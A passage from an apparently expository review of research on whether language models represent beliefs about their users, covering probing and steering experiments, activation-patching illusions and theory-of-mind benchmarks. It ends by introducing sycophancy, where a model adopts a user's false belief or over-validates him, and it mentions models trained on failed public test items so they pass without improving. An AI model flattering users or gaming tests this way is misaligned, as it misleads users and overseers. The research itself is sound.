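| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
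| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

GPT-4 would match replies to users correctly about half the time by guessing. It would do no better if steering only garbled the replies, because garbled text gives no clue about which reply goes with which user. The control probes' scores of 0.93 to 1.00 are therefore good evidence that their directions represent the intended user attributes. The scores are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since a small difference between two replies may be enough to tell them apart. They also don't show that steering towards "female" left the model's view of the user's age or education unchanged.

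One example suggests that steering can change more than the model's beliefs about the user. When a user asked about transportation to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. Believing that a user is poor is a reason to recommend a cheaper connecting flight, but not to deny that direct flights exist. The model may have been leaving out the expensive option and worded this badly, or steering may also have changed its beliefs about flights.

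### Good readings and bad steering

The reading probes identified users more accurately, but the control probes steered better for all four attributes. The control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on 105. Yida Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes were trained on activations the model computes when it is about to handle many different requests. The reading probes were trained on activations from the narrower task of naming an attribute.

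Choi and colleagues found a wider gap between reading and steering. Their decoder answers questions about a model's activations, so they could work backwards from an answer. To change the country the model assumed a user was from, from Switzerland to Lebanon, they had GPT-5.1 write ten questions with answers that fitted Lebanon. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the adjusted activations back into the original model and measured which country it assumed.

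They compared a decoder that read one middle layer with a decoder that read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading, and both decoders' answers moved to the target value during the adjustment. But the original model's behaviour changed to match much more reliably with the all-layer decoder. Reading every layer was not enough by itself. Another decoder read the "keys" and "values", the numbers a model uses to look back at earlier text, at every layer. It read about as well as the others but steered as badly as the single-layer decoder.

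A likely explanation is that adjusting activations until a decoder changes its answer finds whatever affects the decoder, which may not be what affects the model. A second experiment supports this. Choi and colleagues found small sets of individual units, or neurons, that influenced which country the model wrote in a biography box: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Changing those neurons' activity made the model more likely to write the corresponding country, and both decoders' readings changed to match. The single-layer decoder could therefore detect a real change in the model, even though adjusting activations to change the decoder's answer was a poor way to produce one.

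Within a single layer, the best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose one activation equals the user's expertise plus the technicality of the topic, and another equals the technicality alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only expertise. But steering along the probe's direction raises the first activation and lowers the second, so it also changes the model's representation of the topic. If experts and novices discuss the same topics, the model's average activations for the two groups differ only in the first, and steering along that difference doesn't change the model's representation of the topic.

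Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probe was not the best steering direction for truthfulness or sentiment in any of three models, and the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in averages. For sentiment, it had about the same effect, although other directions had a larger one.

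These were not user attributes, but the same problem could affect claims about users. If steering with an age probe has no effect, the model may still be using the user's age, because the probe's direction may be a poor one for steering.

### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues sought a representation of the user that researchers could both read and edit. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same model, a "teacher" and a "student", and changes the weights of neither. The teacher reads a conversation, and the researchers take its activations h at one layer for the last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is a list of 4,096 numbers. A trained matrix A compresses them into a user vector of 128 numbers:

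v = Ah

The student never sees the conversation. It receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, and a second trained matrix, B, adds the user vector to its activations:

h_S′ = h_S + Bv

Training adjusts A and B so that the student answers as the model does when it has read the whole conversation. The loss to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over conversations and 13 user attributes:

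L = E[Σₐ b(a) log(b(a) / b̂(a))]

b(a) is the probability that the model gives to answer a after reading the conversation, and b̂(a) is the student's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is 80% confident that the user is a woman and 20% that the user is a man, while the student gives each 50%. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the student's probabilities were also 80% and 20%.

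The student's only information about this particular user is the 128 numbers in the vector, so it can't be responding directly to words in the conversation. This rules out a simple version of the text-cue explanation. The vector could still contain traces of those words, such as a mention of a husband, if they help predict the answers.

To change the model's view of a user from male to female, the researchers took the average user vector for users the model considers female and subtracted the average for those it considers male. They scaled the difference to a fixed length and added it through B at a chosen strength. They tested 86 such changes on 50 items each, for 4,300 tests per model, and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers flipped. For comparison, they steered with differences between average raw activations and with random vectors, both matched in size to the original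 change.

| Model | Flips, user vector | Flips, raw activations | Flips, random vector | User vector minus random | Mean change in probability, user vector | Mean change in probability, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% | 65 points | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% | 24 points | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% | 29 points | 0.18 | 0.05 |

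Another control kept the user vector and the intended change the same but replaced the trained matrix B with a random one. The trained matrix did better for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, 62 in Qwen3 and 71 in OLMo-3. The method's effect therefore depends on where it writes the information as well as what it writes.

### What the controls leave of the 78%

The headline figure of 78% is for Llama, the model on which the method worked best. Random vectors flipped 13% of Llama's answers, so 65 of the 78 percentage points depend on the vector's direction. The same subtraction leaves only 24 points for Qwen3 and 29 for OLMo-3.

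Steering one attribute also changed the answers about others. In Llama, answers about the 12 other attributes flipped 37% of the time on average, or more than four attributes per edit. Answers about the intended attribute flipped 78% of the time. The 41-point difference is a better starting figure than the 78% for a claim that the model has a separate, editable belief about each attribute.

Some of this spillover may be reasonable. A model that represents a user as having hostile intentions should probably also predict a hostile style of conversation. The directions for four attributes, including the user's intentions and trust in AI, were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical), so changing one almost inevitably changes the others. There is less reason for a user's inferred continent to change with their inferred gender, and an average over 12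 attributes doesn't distinguish reasonable changes from unreasonable ones.

The flip rates are also best cases. For each method, the researchers tried several strengths and kept the one that flipped the most answers without making more than 15% of items impossible to score. This is fair to all the methods but raises every flip rate. A small push can also flip an answer if the model was nearly undecided, and the researchers included items where its two most likely answers were only 5 points apart. The effect is still substantial when measured by the average change in probability, which in Llama was 0.31 with the user vector and 0.04 with random vectors.

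The main limitation is that Holmov and colleagues measured flips with the same kind of multiple-choice question they had used to train A and B. Steering with raw activations involved no such training, so part of the gap between 78% and 21% may exist because A and B learned to control answers to those questions. The evidence for a belief would be stronger if a single edit also changed recommendations and other replies. Holmov and colleagues give examples of this, including a different protagonist in a story and a different film recommendation, but don't report a success rate for such replies. They also find that the intentions a model attributes to its user affect whether it refuses a request.

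Directions learned from planted cues, such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, may not work at all on what a model infers by itself. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on planted cues, following the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts*. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on planted cues but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on planted cues. A researcher who steers with a planted-cue direction may therefore be changing how the model represents a statement about income rather than what it has inferred about the user's income.

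### A new cue or a changed belief

Steering might change a reply in the same way as an extra sentence in the prompt. Adding "I'm a beginner" to a conversation makes the reply simpler, but it doesn't show what the model believed before, and the same may be true of adding a steering vector.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) makes this idea precise. On its account, steering changes the odds the model gives to a concept before it considers the text, and the evidence in the text is then added as usual:

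log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + evidence from the text + push from steering

The paper tested this with personas. As steering became stronger, models' answers matched the persona more often, following the S-shaped curve the equation predicts.

The equation also predicts that the same amount of steering will change the model's belief by different amounts for different users. Suppose the model's odds that a user is a novice are 1 to 4 for one user and 1 to 99 for another, and steering multiplies the odds by 16. The probability rises from 20% to 80% for the first user, but only from 1% to 14% for the second. If steering instead replaced the old belief with a fixed new one, the probability would end up the same for both users.

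A model whose estimate rises to 80% has in one sense changed its belief, but the original evidence is still in the conversation, and the new estimate may be about beginners as a topic rather than this user. *Reading Between the Prompts* also steered models towards a user's stated identity in cases where the user's interests suggested a different one. The models then mentioned the stated identity much more often, even those that had previously declined to name it when asked. The steering may have corrected the models' belief about the user, or it may have only made the group's name more likely to appear in any answer.

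Asking about someone else would help separate these explanations. After steering the model towards a low-income user, a researcher could ask for hotels for the user and, in a separate copy of the conversation, for the user's wealthy aunt. If the model recommends hostels for both, steering has probably introduced the idea of cheapness rather than a belief about the user. If only the recommendations for the user change, a belief about the user becomes a more plausible explanation.

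### Activations outside their normal range

An edited activation may be one that the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common, and give a geometric example. Suppose a model's normal activations for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though both original activations were normal.

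This may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the model. It is a problem if the abnormal state produces the expected answer through a part of the model that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on the claim being made. A developer who only wants to control a chatbot's replies may not care how the edit works, but someone who claims that the chatbot uses a belief about its user does need to care.

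Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which patching gives a misleading result. The network turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output always equals the third number, x.

Suppose we patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The internal state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch used a difference in the first number, which normally has no effect on the output, to change the second, which normally never varies. Yet the network behaves as if its input were 3, so the patched direction seems to carry the input.

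They found a similar effect in the small language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, so the missing last word is "Mary". Patching one direction inside a layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations passed the same check, with an effect of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. (An effect above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

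Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how often edits to a model's internal state work through the wrong mechanism. The pathways had no effect on any of the test prompts unless an edit activated them. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and Liu and Chen used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the pronoun. For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mostly through the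 planted pathway.

Measuring how far the edited activations were from normal ones did not solve the problem. On the pronoun task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to the nearest normal ones than edits that worked properly did.

Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models were more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful edits appeared to depend on abnormal activity when they patched whole activations, added differences between averages or ran the standard search. But their test misses nearly all misleading successes in which only the combination of neuron values is abnormal. It detected at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their normal range.

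Edits based on differences between averages therefore look fairly safe, at least on simple grammatical tasks. Methods that search for an effective edit are more suspect. Belief Self-Distillation and Choi and colleagues' steering both search by gradient descent, although Liu and Chen tested neither. Holmov and colleagues also tried very strong pushes on Llama, up to 1.91 times the average length of its activations at that layer. Keeping edits within the region that activations normally occupy can reduce the risk. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this by following the curved surface on which a model's activations lie, instead of moving in a straight line.

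### What the model detects but hardly acts on

Steering can also succeed when a model makes little use of the information in its normal replies. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people shared something they had made. Some wanted recognition and said they were proud of it, while others wanted criticism and asked the model to be blunt. Both kinds of message ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

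In all six models Kwon tested, a probe identified what the person wanted with 100% accuracy, even with phrasings not in the probe's training data. A word-count classifier scored 48% on the same test, about chance. Yet when people wanted recognition, three of the models left out unsolicited feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. The other three left it out 82% to 93% of the time.

Steering raised the three low scores to between 85% and 98%. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layer 28 produced the desired reply every time, but steering at layer 24 had almost no effect, even though the probe was perfect there. Kwon also compared the chosen direction with 48 random ones in each of two models, measuring how far each could shift the amount of feedback across 24 messages. In both models, the chosen direction had the largest effect, but the best random direction came within one reply of it.

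The steering was not very selective, because at the strength that worked best it also suppressed feedback that people had explicitly requested. The share of those requests that received feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon argues that the direction represents what the person wants, rather than simply suppressing feedback, because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction that predicts feedback. That is some evidence, but changing how the model represented what the person wanted would produce much the same replies as reducing its tendency to criticise. When the distinction was between wanting support and wanting help, a probe again predicted the intent better than word counts did, but random vectors changed replies about as much as the learned direction.

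Kwon's results cast doubt on the inference that a model normally uses a direction if steering along it changes the replies. In the three low-scoring models, steering changed the replies dramatically, although without it the models had often failed to act on the same information. A direction that can control a reply may therefore have had little influence on the original one.

But the low scores don't show that these models ignored what people wanted. Without steering, they gave feedback to 35% to 43% of people who wanted recognition and 68% to 80% of people who asked for criticism. They may have used the intent but given it too little weight, or they may have responded directly to words such as "be blunt". Kwon disabled attention heads one at a time, which corrected at most one reply in sixteen. This suggests that no single head causes the unwanted feedback. A more informative experiment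 would remove the intent direction to see whether the models still gave more feedback to the people who had asked for it.

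## Theory-of-mind tests and their critics

To show that a model represents what its user believes, and not just who the user is, researchers have to distinguish the user's view of the world from the model's own. Developmental psychologists faced the same problem when studying children, and AI researchers have borrowed their tests.

### The false-belief test

In a false-belief test, a character in a story lacks information that the reader has. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 models 40 such tasks. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, each in a fresh session. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something. The right word is "popcorn", which checks that the model has followed the story.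 In the second, Sam calls a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something. The right word is "chocolate", because she has only read the label.

A respondent who could report only the facts would answer "popcorn" both times. Answering "chocolate" to the second question is meant to show that the respondent can distinguish Sam's belief from the truth. The other classic version, often called the Sally–Anne test, involves a moved object. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the respondent must say where John will look for it when he comes back.

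A model might also answer "chocolate" because it answers as if characters in such stories are always wrong, or because it repeats the word on the label. Kosinski therefore wrote three controls for each story, and in these the character's belief is true. In one, Sam looks inside the bag. In another, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes it. Kosinski also swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions. That makes eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model had to complete all 16 correctly to solve the task.

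GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20%. This scoring exaggerates the gap between the two models. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 98.2% of the individual answers right would solve 75% of the tasks, and one that got 90.4% right would solve 20%:

0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75 and 0.904¹⁶ ≈ 0.20

### Small changes to the stories

The first version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, did not include the controls. It reported that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70% of the tasks. Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the best performer at the time, on eight variations of two of the stories.

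When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the cat story, Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was after Mark himself had moved it to the box, and the model gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket.

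The model's answers were inconsistent even within a single story. With the transparent bag, it completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate", as if Sam now knew what she had found. An accidental double space in the prompt reversed this result.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplication problems correctly but cannot work out 213 × 261, nobody would say it knows how to multiply 99% of the time. It has probably memorised the answers to the small ones. Kosinski replies that a few failures on two of 40 tasks don't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency.

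*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) provides evidence for that reply. The researchers changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. Often the models failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The question about Mark doesn't depend on transparency, so it looks like better evidence against the model, though the altered story adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which could suggest that somebody moved the cat again.

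Kosinski's own controls supported Ullman's case more strongly than the eight stories did. Another GPT-3 model, from November 2022, solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised them, and 20% once it also had to pass the true-belief controls. The January 2022 model fell from 70% in the first version to 5% in the revised one. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, so whatever method it used was less fragile.

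Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested the alterations more systematically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.) On stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the standard questions about beliefs correctly. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or the object was on a container instead of in it.

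A model that guessed on these stories would have scored around 50%, so GPT-4's score of zero suggests that it was applying the ending of the standard story every time. GPT-4 was better than an older model at the familiar story but worse at its variants, where the older model had scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people rarely write about a character who sees something obvious, and that training models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail, such as a false label, as important.

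### People fail some of them too

This reasoning assumes that anyone with a theory of mind could handle the alterations. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that they did significantly worse than the people. Ullman's results are therefore still evidence of a difference between models and people, though a smaller one than the word "trivial" suggests.

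Strachan and colleagues also ran a wider set of tests. People and models both made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints, but worse on stories about a faux pas. In one of these, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or didn't, GPT-4 was right every time. It had avoided committing to an answer, much as Llama-2-Chat tended to avoid naming a user's gender.

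Llama 2 70B had the opposite problem. It beat people on the faux pas stories, but in all of them the speaker didn't know. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions that either implied that the speaker knew or gave no hint either way, and Llama's answers to the two hardly differed. Its success probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. A chatbot with the same tendency would be right about every user who lacked the relevant information, so it would look perceptive on a test that included only such users.

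### Matching the answer or the method

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to an ambiguity. "The model has a theory of mind" can mean that its answers about mental states match people's, or that it infers those states from behavior the way people do. Kosinski's results support the first claim, while Ullman and Shapira were looking for evidence against the second, so both sides could be right.

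They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good one for children.

How a model reaches its answers matters more to a claim about users if belief is an inner state than if it is a pattern of behaviour. Hu and colleagues prefer to study how models reach their answers, but they warn that harder tests don't automatically reveal this. An altered story may also require knowledge of physics or a longer memory, and a model could fail for lack of either. Wording can mislead too, as when one story introduces a false label with the word "confusingly", which suggests that somebody is about to be confused. A model can also be right by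 luck. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, the model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there.

Closed models create a further problem, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". A developer can train a model on published examples that it failed, and the model then passes them without getting better at the general task. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that don't change, adding controls for every extra demand and measuring how people do. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, likewise ask for controls that rule out associative learning, as researchers demand in animal studies.

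### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

Models newer than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 still get uneven results on newer and broader tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items covering 46 kinds of task, and found large differences in performance and persistent weaknesses in particular areas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories models find difficult. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories. Training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, but this could mean either that models had learned to track beliefs or that they had learned what ExploreToM's stories are like.

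*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) provides a more useful result for claims about users. Its 1,147 two-sentence stories describe everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is aware of the mould, and the second is whether she will pay or report it. For the third, the model is told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

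| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always answered that characters like Mary didn't know about problems like the mould, but in more than a third of stories it predicted that they would act as if they did. This gap between the two answers persisted in a model as strong as GPT-5, though later models may do better.

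A model could score 100% in the first column by always answering "no", because the character is unaware in every story. Llama-3.2-1B may have reached 91.8% this way, while a model three times its size scored 62.1%. The third question is also ambiguous, since "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Is buying mouldy chips a good idea?" But neither problem explains the mistakes about what Mary will do next.

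Gu and colleagues then reminded models of their own answers to the first question. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised accuracy on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9% and on judgement from 24.9% to 84.1%. Asking it to think step by step raised them only to 77.2% and 39.4%. Claude could therefore use the information when it was in the prompt, but often didn't use it otherwise. A chatbot might similarly give the right answer when a user asks "Do I know about the recall?" and then write instructions that assume she does.

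### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only whether a model can predict what a character will do. They call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them *functional* theory of mind. People who have one ability usually have the other, so psychologists have had little reason to test them separately.

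Their demonstration uses Rock, Paper, Scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move, such as Rock. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Literal performance is how often the model predicts the opponent's next move. Functional performance is the average regret, or how much worse the model does per round than the best possible player:

regret per round = (1/T) Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

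T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the best player's. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, the best player always plays Paper and earns 1 per round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1.

Llama-2 70B Chat correctly predicted its opponent's moves 92.1% of the time. Its regret was 0.857, not much better than random play, but would have been 0.119 if it had acted on those predictions. Mixtral, the best language model in this experiment, correctly predicted 96.7% of moves. Its regret was 0.542, but would have been 0.050 if it had acted on its predictions. A simple program that learned from its rewards which move was best had a regret of 0.083, lower than any language model's actual regret.

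These are old models, and their literal scores are weak evidence of any theory of mind. After 50 Rocks in a row, a model can predict another just by continuing the pattern. Riemer and colleagues would accept this, because they define both abilities by results and don't require the model to represent the opponent's mind. The game does show that a model can hold a correct prediction about someone without the prediction affecting what it does. Gemma showed a milder version of this when it recommended flights that didn't fit what it had said the user preferred.

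A chatbot's job mostly calls for functional theory of mind, since users want answers that suit them and rarely want a forecast of their own behaviour. Some benchmarks have moved in that direction. *FANToM* (2023) replaced stories with conversations in which the participants have unequal information. Hu and colleagues report that models did poorly on it, even after fine-tuning or when they reasoned step by step. Conversations are closer to what a chatbot deals with, but the model is still answering questions about conversations it isn't part of. *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents, which have to act on what they infer. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) instead uses Schelling points, which are choices that people can coordinate on without communicating.

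### When the user states a false belief

The simplest case is a belief that the user states outright. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) collected 500 true sentences and wrote a false counterpart of each. They put these into 13 question templates and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. In one template, the user states a belief and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes, whether or not the belief is true.

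The models were right 92.1% of the time for true beliefs but only 54.4% for false ones. When GPT-4o read that the user believed cracking their knuckles would give them arthritis, it replied that it could not determine whether they believed this. Accuracy was 80.7% when the false belief belonged to a third person, as in "James believes that…".

Neither the text-cue explanation nor the belief explanation easily accounts for this result. The answer is in the prompt almost word for word, so a model that matched the question to the text should get nearly everything right. Yet the models made errors, and made more of them when the belief was false and the user's own. Perhaps they treated the question as a request to check the claim, since someone who says "I believe this" and immediately asks "Do I believe this?" does seem to be inviting doubt. Developers also train models to correct their users'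 mistakes, and have less reason to train them to correct the mistakes of someone else, such as James.

So the 54.4% score doesn't show that the models failed to represent what the user believed. A model that replied "Actually, cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" and then chose "no" would be marked wrong, although that reply makes sense only to someone who thinks otherwise. But the 26-point gap between "I" and "James" shows that a model's score on stories about other people, which almost all theory-of-mind tests use, can be a poor guide to how it handles the same belief in its user.

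### Other people's beliefs inside the model

A model that gives the wrong answer may still represent the belief. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true for someone who knew the whole story. Editing the activations along the directions found by the probes greatly changed the model's scores on theory-of-mind questions. Mohsen Jamali and colleagues had earlier found information about true and false beliefs in models' activations, using stories written for single-neuron recordings in people.

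Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, tested how robust such readings are. Probes read characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models and in fine-tuned ones, but their accuracy also changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the new wording should have helped. Large drops in accuracy from one prompt to another fit poorly with a stable inner record of the belief, although the record could be stable and the probe's direction may fail to carry over.

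The most detailed account of how a model uses these representations is *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The researchers swapped activations between runs and found that the model labels characters, objects and states by their order in the story and stores the labels that belong together in the same place. When asked what a character believes, the model uses the labels to look back to the right state. If the story includes a statement that one character could see the other, a further step lets the model add what the observer saw.

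This meets the use requirement better than a probe can, because swapping the labels changes the model's answer. But the model retrieves the right entry when a question requires it, and might not represent what a character believes until then. Hu and colleagues caution that researchers who look inside a model still have to define what would count as a belief.

All of this work concerns characters, not the model's user. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a user's traits are stored in much the same form as those of invented characters, so the mechanism used for characters might also track a user's beliefs. But a trait such as height is not a belief, and the difference between "I believe" and "James believes" is a reason to test directly how models represent users' beliefs.

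### A test aimed at the user

Suppose a model manages a team's files and can read a log that the team cannot. Dana, the user, tells it that she saved a report in the Drafts folder. Omar then moves it to the Archive folder. Later, Dana asks the model for a one-sentence reminder to print the report. If the model represents her as thinking the report is still in Drafts, it should mention the move. If she already knows about the move, it should use the sentence for something else. Nobody asks the model what Dana believes, so it can't avoid that question or mistake it for a request to check a fact.

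The important controls vary who was away and who found out:

| What happens | Does Dana know? | Model that tracks her belief | Model that reports every move | Model that reports a move if anyone was away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar moves the report while Dana is away | No | Reports it | Reports it | Reports it |
| Dana watches Omar move it | Yes | Doesn't | Reports it | Doesn't |
| Dana watches Omar move it while Priya is away | Yes | Doesn't | Reports it | Reports it |
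| Dana is away but reads a notification of the move | Yes | Doesn't | Reports it | Reports it |
| Dana is at her desk, busy with another file | No | Reports it | Reports it | Doesn't |

With only the first two rows, a model that responds to the mention of an absence would look the same as one that tracks Dana's belief. The last three rows tell them apart. A simple score is the difference between two rates:

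D = P(reports the move | Dana doesn't know) − P(reports the move | Dana knows)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model reports the move to 90% of users who don't know about it and 80% of those who do, a difference (D) of 0.10. Another model reports it to 70% and 10%, so its D is 0.60. The first model tells more of the users who need to be told, but the second provides much better evidence that it takes account of what users know. With 100 different stories in each group, the standard error of the first model's D would be 0.05, so 0.10 would be only weak evidence of any difference.

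Several easier controls are also needed. The researcher should ask where the report is in a separate copy of the conversation, to check that the model followed the move. Half the stories should swap the two folders, each folder should appear equally often, and no story should include words like "unfortunately" that hint at a mistake. People should take the test too, because some of them may repeat news that Dana already has. The researcher should also write a version in which the user is someone other than Dana and asks for a reminder to send to Dana. If D is large for that version and small when Dana is the user, the model can track what people know but does so less well for the person it is talking to.

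If the model is open, the researcher can also take activations from a run in which Dana saw the report being moved and patch them into a run in which she didn't. The warning should disappear, and the model should now predict that she will open Archive first. Its answer about where the report is should stay the same. If that answer also changes, the patch has altered the model's representation of the report's location, and the missing warning is no longer evidence about how the model represents Dana's belief.

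## Whether sycophancy requires a belief about the user

A model that warned Dana about the moved report would be correcting her false belief. Models sometimes do the reverse and adopt the user's mistake, which is called factual sycophancy. For example, a model might correctly answer "Jupiter" when asked which planet has the shortest day, but answer "Mercury" if the user adds that she thinks it is Mercury. Social sycophancy is excessive support for what a user has done, felt or made, often where there is no plain fact to get wrong. A model might assure a man who forgot his sister's wedding that he has nothing to apologise for.

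The word "sycophancy" implies a motive. A courtier who praises the king's bad poem knows the poem is bad, knows the king likes it, and wants his favour. If models work like that, factual sycophancy is evidence of a fairly rich belief about the user. But a model could produce the answer "Mercury" in simpler ways.

### Three routes to the wrong answer

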